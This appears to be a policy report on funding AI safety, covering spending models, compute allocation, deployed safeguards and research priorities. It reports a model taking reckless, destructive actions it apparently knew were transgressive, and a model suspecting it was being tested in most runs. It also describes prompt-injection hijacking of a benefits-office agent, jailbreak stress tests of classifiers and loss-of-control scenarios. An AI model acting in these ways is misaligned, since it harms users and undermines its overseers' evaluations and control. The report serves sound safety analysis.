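| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Twenty years until the danger, not ten | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

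Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, mostly those with a small risk and ineffective spending, and 65% gave at least 1%.

These figures are inconsistent with others in the same March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Yet Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP to the person who pays. That person would spend more than two and a half times what removing all of this risk is worth, but would remove only two thirds of it.

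The cause seems to be that the draft measures spending against ten years' income but the value of life against one year's, which makes life count ten times too much. Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this, and the best level of spending in the baseline then falls to zero. It rises above zero once the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher. The best level of spending depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so Jones's 15.8% is correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a risk of 1%, counting one future generation can also justify spending about 5% of GDP. Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios without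 any concern for future people, but with the corrected units that is doubtful unless the risk is well above 1%.

The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Jones assumes that early spending is only slightly more effective than later spending. If returns are logarithmic instead, a small programme could be well worth funding even where Jones's curve puts optimal spending at zero. Current programmes are small. One per cent of US GDP is about $850 per person each year, while the AI Security Institute's 2025/26 budget was about £1 per person in the UK.

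Jones's model takes the development of AI as given, so it can't be used to divide money between safety and capability research. It also covers anything that lowers the risk, including slower use of AI, and research might be a small part of that.

### Where extra safety computing should come from

Unlike Jones, Gan models how a leading AI developer divides its computing power, which is fixed at any moment, among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If a regulator wants more for safety, the developer must take it from customers or capability research.

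Gan's model starts with 50% of computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% with customers, and total computing doubles every six months. It covers the 18 months between AI that can do all of a developer's programming and AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time.

Three relationships drive the model. Capability advances with the square root of the computing behind it, so halving the research share slows progress to 71% of its former pace and delays the endpoint by about four months. Safety knowledge grows faster with more computing, but only a little, since half of the learning needs no dedicated computing at all. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. The danger per month is:

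danger = (danger from operating at this level of capability + danger from advancing) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The regulator tries to minimise the total danger. It must not reduce the services customers would have received in the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delay any level of capability by more than a year.

One of the four propositions Gan proves about this set-up compares how much danger computing from each source removes. The same amount from either source supports the same safety research, but taking it from capability research also slows progress. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also leaves people exposed for longer at each level of capability. In the baseline, the extra time matters more, and computing taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than computing from the other source. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the longer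 exposure matters more, and computing taken from capability research removes less danger.

Another proposition accounts for the effect on customers. If capability research slows, they wait longer for better models and for the computing that this research will release when it finishes. In the baseline, the computing for extra safety work should come from customers if they would get more than 63.5% of all computing after the endpoint, because delay would then hurt them a lot. Otherwise it should come from capability research. A further proposition gives conditions under which a stricter regulator should take more from capability research, since each additional cut hurts customers more than the last. The remaining proposition is that safety's share relative to customers' should be highest at the start, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

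The table gives some of the numerical results. Every rule except the first costs customers the same 11.5%.

| Rule | Capability research (%) | Safety (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Longest delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 | 5 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50 | 14.8 | 57.7 | 0 |
| Customers pay, two stages | 50 | 25.8, then 5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50 | over a third, falling to 5 | 51.0 | 0 |
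| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7 | 14.3 | 54.8 | 1.2 |

The last row applies if customers can't use the computing that capability research eventually releases. At least at this budget, better timing reduces the risk more than changing who pays does.

The answer about whether to take computing from capability research or from customers could easily change. If research uses more than 63.5% of computing at the start, the computing should come from research, however much customers can use later. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% supports taking it from research, but that figure covers everything except paying customers, including free users and other internal work, so research's true share could be below 63.5%. The threshold also depends on how quickly customers tire of extra AI services. Somewhat different assumptions about that lower it to 43% or raise it to 240%, and a threshold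 above 100% means that the computing should always come from research.

The risk figures come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a guess that good regulation could lower it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a year's pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be, which is the most important number in the model. That number therefore depends on an illustrative figure and on Gan's interpretation of a guess about regulation.

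Not much of this applies directly to public grants. A regulator that moves a developer's computing from capability to safety research slows the frontier noticeably, but moving a research council's grant has almost no such effect. If £100 million is 0.1% of the world's capability research, moving it would delay Gan's endpoint by about four hours. The move would fund safety research but gain practically no extra time, so the money could just as well come from the budget for roads or hospitals. The case for taking it from capability research must therefore depend on what capability grants achieve.

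The result on timing carries over better. A government that expects danger to grow with capability should fund safety research early, provided the findings still apply to later models. Waiting makes sense if better AI will soon make safety research much cheaper. In Gan's baseline, waiting could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough.

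Gan's model includes 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, a regulator who fixes the shares without knowing which version is true faces at most 0.15 percentage points more risk at the 11.5% budget than one who knows. When a unit of safety computing also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, the difference reaches 5.9 points. A funder may therefore gain more from testing whether a safety method raises capability than from arguing about how productive safety research is.

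### Fixed shares

Many proposals name a share of funding without modelling it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Its signatories include some of the best-known researchers in the field.

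The paper justifies its figure of one third in half a sentence, by the size of the stakes and by comparison with what funders spend on capabilities. The rest of the paper argues that safety problems won't disappear as models improve, that few people have worked on many of them, and that preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too early. These arguments support a much larger share than the 1 to 3% of publications that the paper attributes to safety, but they don't show why the share should be one third rather than one fifth or one half.

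Under logarithmic returns, one third is the right share for safety if capability research has twice the weight of safety research. That weighting seems reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues do not defend it. Under the two-stage rule in Gan's model, safety gets about a third of the computing used for research at first and 9% later. This is weak support for one third, given where the model's risk figures come from, and it suggests a share that falls over time.

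Whether a government meets a fixed share also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Bengio and colleagues include tools to defend against biological threats and cyberattacks that AI makes worse. On that definition, most of the UK's October 2026 package would count, and the government could claim to have passed one third without paying for any more work on how AI systems behave. On the strict definition, the package falls well short. A government can also reach the target by cutting capability research, without producing any additional safety.

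The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem of definition. It proposes that regulators require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the whole cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. The share would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% once the requirement seemed to be improving safety.

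A company may keep its best production code out of experiments that it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real systems. Publication removes the company's motive for disguising capability work, but published capability results still help everyone build stronger models. Even so, starting with a low share and raising it as evidence arrives is better than choosing a final figure in advance, and a research council could do the same. It could add £10 million, check what the projects achieved and how good the best rejected applications were, and then decide on the next £10 million.

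A fixed share has the advantage that people can understand it and notice when somebody breaks it, whereas few could tell whether a developer was following a twelve-stage rule. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated from staff's best-effort labels that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, which anyone can see is far from one third.

### What every answer depends on

A simple calculation shows how much is unknown. At $10 million per life, £100 million (about $133 million) is the value of 13 lives. In a country of 340 million people, research that costs this much justifies its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 25 million. The table compares that reduction with what the money might achieve if the risk is 1%.

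| Assumption | Cut in the risk from $133 million |
|---|---|
| Needed to break even | 1 in 25 million |
| Jones's baseline curve | 1 in 63 million |
| Logarithmic returns, where doubling a £1 billion field removes a hundredth of the risk | 1 in 73,000 |

The research is a poor use of money under one assumption and worth about 350 times its cost under the other. The size of the risk is the same in both, but they differ in how much research reduces that risk and how quickly the returns to research diminish. No existing evidence can settle either question for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

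If the risk is ten times as large, the same proportional reduction is worth ten times as much, which can raise Jones's corrected answer from zero to 15.8% of GDP. But in Gan's model, the answer to who should pay is the same whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 5% or 75%.

The productivity of safety research is probably the most important unknown, since even a large risk doesn't justify funding research that doesn't reduce it. At Gan's baseline productivity, one rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. When Gan assumes a quarter of that productivity, nearly the same rule lowers it only from 97.9% to 96.8%.

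For smaller and more frequent harms, a funder can measure the effect of safety work instead of guessing it. For example, if the benefits office adds a second detector, it can use its counts of hijackings to judge whether such an improvement is worth paying for again.

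## Which safety techniques have reached deployed systems?

Companies and testers now use at least six kinds of safety technique in or around widely used AI systems. They train models on human or AI feedback, filter training data, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, read models' internal activity, mark generated media, and run evaluations on shared software. Several do well in published tests, but there is almost no published evidence on how much harm any of them prevents in use.

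The table gives an early piece of research and an early use for each technique, dated by publication or release.

| Technique | Early research | Early use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Filtering harmful training data | No clear start, since it grew out of ordinary data cleaning | OpenAI's DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Unknown |
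| Classifiers trained on a written policy | Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Probes of a model's internal activity | University of Montreal, 2016 | Google's Gemini, by January 2026 | Up to 10 years |
| Watermarks | Work on digital images in the 1990s | Google's SynthID, 2023 | About 30 years |
| Shared evaluation software | UK AI Security Institute, from 2023 | Inspect, released May 2024 | Under a year |

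The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting spam filters as early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, would make the delay decades instead of months. The table also includes only techniques that reached deployed systems, so it can't show how long a typical safety idea takes to get there. AI safety has no equivalent of medicine's estimates of how long discoveries take to enter everyday practice.

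### Training on human and AI feedback

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) reports that this method, published in 2017, was meant to save human judges' time. Its developers tried it on agents in games and physics simulators, where a model that had learned people's preferences, called a reward model, could take over the scoring.

OpenAI applied the idea to language models in InstructGPT. Before the feedback stage, people wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split the rankings into pairs for the reward model to learn from. (A ranking of four answers with two tied for last place gives five pairs.)

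Having people rank answers is expensive, so developers often let another AI model pick the better one. Spelda and Stritecky note that this made larger-scale training possible but somewhat reduced public participation, because fewer people have a say in what counts as a good answer. People still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists choosing between answers among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

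The early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback was privately funded. Donors supported OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, and Google owned DeepMind. Companies adopted the method because it made a better product, but its effect on safety is much less clear. Spelda and Stritecky argue that it adapts a model to following instructions but can't guarantee the model is safe. Raters are inconsistent, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from their choices, and nobody can rate an example of every harmful ability. Testing afterwards covers only a sample of the conversations a model might have.

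A method that prevents most bad answers would be worth having even without a guarantee that it prevents them all, but a developer has to check the result again for every new model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its answers improved when it received the written safety instructions that the company's website includes with each conversation.

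### Filtering training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. Software checks each document against lists of websites or words, or a classifier estimates whether the document teaches something harmful, and the developer drops documents that fail. Making a model forget something after pretraining is hard, so the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model.

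The evidence that filtering training data works is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to do little about simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, or about very narrow scientific topics. Several teams have used it to greatly reduce models' knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons, but a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, found it ineffective. Model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed, which makes these results hard to compare.

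One of the successful teams came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute, so public money paid for part of that work. Its filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. A filtering mistake can cost far more than the filter, because a developer may not discover it until the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. Cyber security is particularly difficult to filter because so much of the knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses.

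The best evidence from real use comes from two image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, released in April 2022. OpenAI also filtered requests and finished images, required users to register, and kept the model on its own servers. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model. The model's training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material, and anyone who downloaded it could switch off its image filter.

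Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 for this on a large scale. US reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, although these include other offences and other models. Comparing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2 can't isolate the effect of data filtering, because OpenAI, unlike Stability AI, could also suspend users, but it is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards as a whole made a difference.

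### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a written "constitution" that describes which content is allowed and which isn't. A language model generates many examples of both, and the classifiers learn to tell them apart. In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer as Claude generated it.

In May 2025, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that screen traffic to protect against misuse for weapons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how developers screen traffic, gives Anthropic's original results. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

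*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that those drawbacks limited where Anthropic could use the system, and describes the company's attempt to reduce them. The team first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads an answer together with the request. That took more computation, so the team added a small classifier that checks everything and passes only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Paid testers then tried to obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a weakness is classed as serious if it produced fairly detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

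| System | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Computing cost (first version = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 1 |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.3 |

The savings are more certain than the gain in protection. Testers found two weaknesses in 226,000 queries, when the first version's rate would predict about four, so the difference could easily be luck. Finding five when the old rate would predict about 11 is better evidence, but Anthropic had also changed the questions and how it paid testers. Some of the savings came from more efficient classifiers and software, since the updated larger classifier cost a third as much to run even when used alone.

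The final version adds a check on Claude's internal activity and uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. If the single classifier's overhead was the original 23.7%, the new overhead is under 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew out answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic also ran the system silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of conversations. At that rate, it would interrupt about 500 conversations per million, compared with the 3,800 extra refusals per million that the first version caused.

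These figures measure how hard the safeguard is to bypass and how often it blocks harmless requests. They don't include weapons projects that the classifiers stopped, which are too rare and secret to count.

Classifiers now also affect which products a company can sell. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users direct access to Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers still block some harmless work. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

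### Tools that read a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text probably belongs to the category the probe was trained to detect. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 at the University of Montreal, a public university, as fundamental research into what the layers of a network represent.

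*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the public version of Gemini. A probe adds very little work because it uses activations the model already computes. In the team's tests, the best probes made about as few errors as language models that checked the same requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

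Combining the probe with a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe allows requests that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest, about 8% of requests, to the language model for a second check.

The probes needed a lot of engineering before they were ready for use. Probes trained on short requests worked poorly on long ones, and training them on long texts cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues got better results when the probe used the highest scores in a text instead of an average. They report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The reported error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the probes have stopped in Gemini.

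Companies also use interpretability in checks before release. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was "aware" that these actions were transgressive while it took them. This finding helps developers tell whether the model misunderstood the rules or disregarded them, which may need different remedies, but it doesn't by itself prevent such actions.

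The Singapore Consensus doubts the practical value of interpretability. Probes are a reasonable counterexample, but a modest one, because a probe can detect a dangerous request without anyone understanding how the model would answer it.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a pattern in an image, a recording or a text that people don't notice but software can detect. A simple text watermark uses a secret key to mark half of all words as favoured at each point, and the model picks those words slightly more often than it otherwise would. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, a detector would find about 100 favoured words, and the chance of it finding 130 or more is less than one in 50,000. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of the tool that made or edited it.

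Google DeepMind introduced its watermark, SynthID, for images in 2023 and later extended it to text. The company tested the text version on about 20 million Gemini answers and found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. The main standard for provenance labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. OpenAI began attaching C2PA labels to its generated images in 2024. Companies did most of this work, although the BBC's involvement brought in some public money.

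The Gemini test shows that a watermark needn't make a product worse. It doesn't show whether watermarks lead fewer people to believe fakes, which also depends on whether anyone checks for the mark. Adoption is still patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only three supported watermarks or similar marks on the media they generated.

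Open-weight models are harder to watermark. Some watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model, and people who download the model can leave that software out. Developers can build a watermark into the model itself, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to a model can make current watermarks undetectable.

### The UK institute's evaluation software

Inspect is the clearest example of a safety tool that a public body produced and others use. The UK's AI Security Institute built it for its own evaluations and released it for free in May 2024, about six months after the government set up the institute. METR, an independent group that tests advanced models, later decided to switch from its own software to Inspect.

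An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring the results. For the benefits office, the tasks could be a thousand letters, some with planted instructions. The procedure would let the agent read each letter and use a copy of the claims database, and the rule would check whether the agent approved a payment it shouldn't have. Inspect runs the agent in an isolated environment and records every step. Another institute can then repeat the test on a different model without writing new software.

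Free evaluation software saves evaluators work and makes their results easier to compare, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. It also doesn't make companies share their tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only one of 13 companies, IBM, had published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat it.

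### What surveys find in place

Individual successes may not represent the whole market. The AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the developers disclosed in documentation, papers and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Developers of only four agents gave substantive responses. The table shows how many agents had public evidence of each measure.

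| Measure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a process for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer or network | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent as well as the underlying model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

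The index has eight safety entries for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. A benefits office would probably buy a business agent. Seven of the 13 business products came with safeguards the customer could set up but no documented isolation, so the office's own staff would be responsible for much of the protection.

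Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so an empty entry may mean that a developer has a safeguard but doesn't describe it. The reverse problem is at least as serious, because the count includes any developer that mentions a defence against prompt injection, however badly the defence works.

The transparency index better separates safeguards that companies disclose from those they have shown to work. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 items of information about their main models. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in post-training. Five of the eight explained which risks each one addressed, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published measurements of how well their safeguards worked. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat those measurements.

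The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues made the test harder, introducing 55 new items and tightening others, and added companies that scored poorly. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. The scores measure disclosure, so IBM's 95 shows that the company disclosed a great deal, not that its models are safe.

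Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in three sentences or fewer, and some of the six described post-training data rather than the much larger pretraining set. One family, gpt-oss, had documented tests of what users could do by retraining it for harmful purposes. None mentioned training to resist such changes, staged release, or ways to trace copies of the model. Casper and colleagues stress that a missing mention doesn't prove that a developer did nothing.

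*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may not want to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. They also have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence, because a detailed description of a strong safeguard can help an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests letting outside evaluators examine filters and their settings in a controlled environment, with limited access and a record of what they do. A funder could require this kind of access as a condition of supporting a developer.

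Published successes are similarly biased. Anthropic's staff wrote the paper on its classifiers, and Google's staff wrote the one on its probes. A company that abandoned a safeguard because it annoyed customers has little reason to publish a paper about it.

### How much public money contributed

Public money contributed at several points in these histories, but it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. Linear probes came from a public university, but they apply a simple statistical method to a new kind of data, so Google might well have thought of them by the time it needed a cheap monitor. The UK institute helped show that data filtering can work, but Anthropic and other groups were studying the same question.

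The case that public funding made a difference is stronger for Inspect. Companies already had evaluation software, but they have less reason to maintain a free tool that helps outsiders test their models. But METR had already written its own software, so without Inspect the field might have settled on another free tool. Funders can measure what their funding changed more easily if they plan for it, for example by comparing entrants with non-entrants in a contest such as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, or hospitals with and without a programme to monitor clinical AI.

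Public funding seems to have played only a small part in the original development of training on human feedback and of Anthropic's classifiers. In both cases, the researchers worked at the company that adopted the technique, which had access to the model and a commercial reason to use the result. A university team usually has neither, so how quickly these two techniques were deployed is a poor guide to what an ordinary grant could achieve.

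### Why known techniques go unused

The Singapore Consensus points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers a way to sort the reasons organisations didn't use them. Sometimes experts disagree about what works, sometimes a new AI practice conflicts with established ways of managing risk, and sometimes organisations carry out an agreed practice badly or not at all. Research can help most with disagreement among experts, and can help with poor or missing implementation only where a technical obstacle is the cause.

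Cost is often an obstacle to deployment. According to Kramár and colleagues, checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of running a system if the second model is as capable as the first. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and *Exstill* cites the company's acknowledgement that this takes significant computing power. A large developer can afford this more easily than a small supplier of software for benefits offices. Encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues made an existing safeguard much cheaper without an obvious loss of protection. A public funder could pay for similar work on safeguards for smaller buyers.

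Performance losses are harder to eliminate. A classifier that blocks more attacks usually blocks more legitimate work too, and a filter that removes dangerous biology also removes some useful biology. Most of this loss falls on biologists and security researchers, and a developer that loses them as customers may loosen the safeguard. Better measurements of false alarms would at least let buyers see how much legitimate use they are giving up.

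Some buyers can't install a technique even if it is cheap and accurate. A probe needs the model's activations, and a benefits office that rents a model over the internet normally receives only its answers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that works for one model and one fixed policy, and leaves open whether it would transfer to other deployed systems. The office could ask its supplier to add a probe, but the supplier may also be renting the model. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents developed outside the largest AI companies and China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A grant for better probes would not help the office much unless one of those companies agreed to run them.

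The lack of a common standard hinders watermarking. A newspaper checking a picture may need a different detector for each company's watermark, and a picture without one could be genuine or come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Each company therefore gains little by adopting watermarks before the others. The Singapore Consensus describes the same barrier to several protections against child sexual abuse material, although it considers the science behind them fairly mature.

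It is less clear whether developers have deployed techniques that make open-weight models resist harmful retraining. The survey found no mention of them for any of its ten model families. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use the techniques, may use them without saying so, or may lack methods that work well enough. More research would make sense if the methods are inadequate, while a reporting requirement would show whether developers use existing ones.

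Often nobody has a duty to act. Companies that sell tools for building agents tend to leave safeguards to their customers, who can't inspect the underlying model and may assume the seller has dealt with the problem. Some large developers now face legal requirements. To comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Anthropic uses a formal framework for assessing and reducing the most serious risks. These rules mainly apply to companies that develop models, and a small supplier that adds a claims database and a user interface may have no comparable duty.

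Research can do little when the main problem is a company's choice, as it was with Stable Diffusion. Stability AI could have filtered the model's training data without a new discovery, because OpenAI had done so for DALL-E 2 four months earlier. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight video models are now repeating this pattern, and that websites distributing the models worsen the harm when they don't remove versions built for abuse. A public funder could pay for better filters and for tools that help those websites find such versions, but somebody would still have to require the companies to use them.

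## Should safety money go to usable techniques or to fundamental research?

Public funders should pay for both usable safety techniques and fundamental research, but no evidence supports a particular split. There is better evidence about which projects to avoid. A three-year plan built around today's models is risky, whether its goal is a product or a theory, because developers may replace those models several times before it ends.

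The science agency with the two benefits office proposals could face this choice inside its safety budget. One team wants to run the hijacking detector on the office's real mail. Another wants to find out what inside a model makes it treat text as an order. If the second team succeeded, developers might build agents that never obey a claimant's letter, and the office wouldn't need a detector. But the team could spend three years without finding an answer, while the office kept losing money.

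### The case for usable techniques

Some of the harm is happening now. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The week before, an attack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though officials were still investigating.

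These attacks are a reason to want protection soon, but they don't strengthen the case for every usable technique equally. A detector for planted instructions does nothing against an outsider who uses AI to break into a computer network. Reports of such attacks can also rise because security staff have started looking for signs of AI.

A funder can also check whether a usable technique works. After six months of real mail, the agency would know whether hijackings had fallen and how many innocent letters the detector had flagged. If the detector didn't work, the agency could stop paying for it. A theory of why models obey text could look promising for ten years without anyone knowing whether it was right.

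Practical use also reveals problems that a theory leaves out, even when the theory is mathematically correct. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and proofs that it met its specification, the written statement of what it should do. A checking program accepted 49,280 steps of these proofs, but the software still had some defects, including an encoder that worked for only one of its possible settings. The proofs were sound, but the specification had a gap, and people often find such gaps only when they try to use the software.

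### The case for fundamental research

Today's safety techniques may stop working on stronger systems. De Zoete and Burnikell, who run the UK's AI Security Institute, warned the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that current techniques have "significant limitations" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

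Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes more of the letter, which states that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute was also worried about the speed of AI development, because companies now use AI to build their next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that continues, AI systems could take over more of the development work just as people become less able to monitor them. The directors believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

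There are two reasons to expect trouble. Training on human feedback depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is harder when the answer is a very large program or a proof that few people can follow. Evaluations depend on models behaving the same way in a test as they do in use. Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A careful trial at the benefits office wouldn't help with either problem, because it can only find failures that today's agent already has.

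The letter describes a lack of evidence that current methods will work, which is weaker than evidence that they will fail. Nobody has reliable evidence that fundamental research will produce better methods in time, either. The directors run an institute that does safety research, so they benefit if that research is seen as important. But their staff test advanced models directly, and few people are better placed to judge.

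The government responded mainly with work close to practical use. The Prime Minister's Office promised proposals for international standards, independent evaluation and tougher rules on cyber security. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence. All of this may be worthwhile, but little of it would obviously produce the methods the letter says are missing.

Resolution, an organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, argues for combining theory with automation. Few people can do the theory, and AI systems could supply much of the missing labour. People have reason to distrust research by AI systems, but they can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever found it. However, somebody still has to decide what to prove, and a thousand proofs about a simplified model of an agent might reveal nothing about an agent working in a benefits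 office.

### What specialists preferred in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to compare practical and theoretical work directly. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published papers in the areas under study, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Only one of those who gave their background worked mainly for a government.

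The survey covered 105 research areas. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area is important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It is tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their two average ratings. The table shows the top six and three that respondents considered important but harder to advance.

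| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
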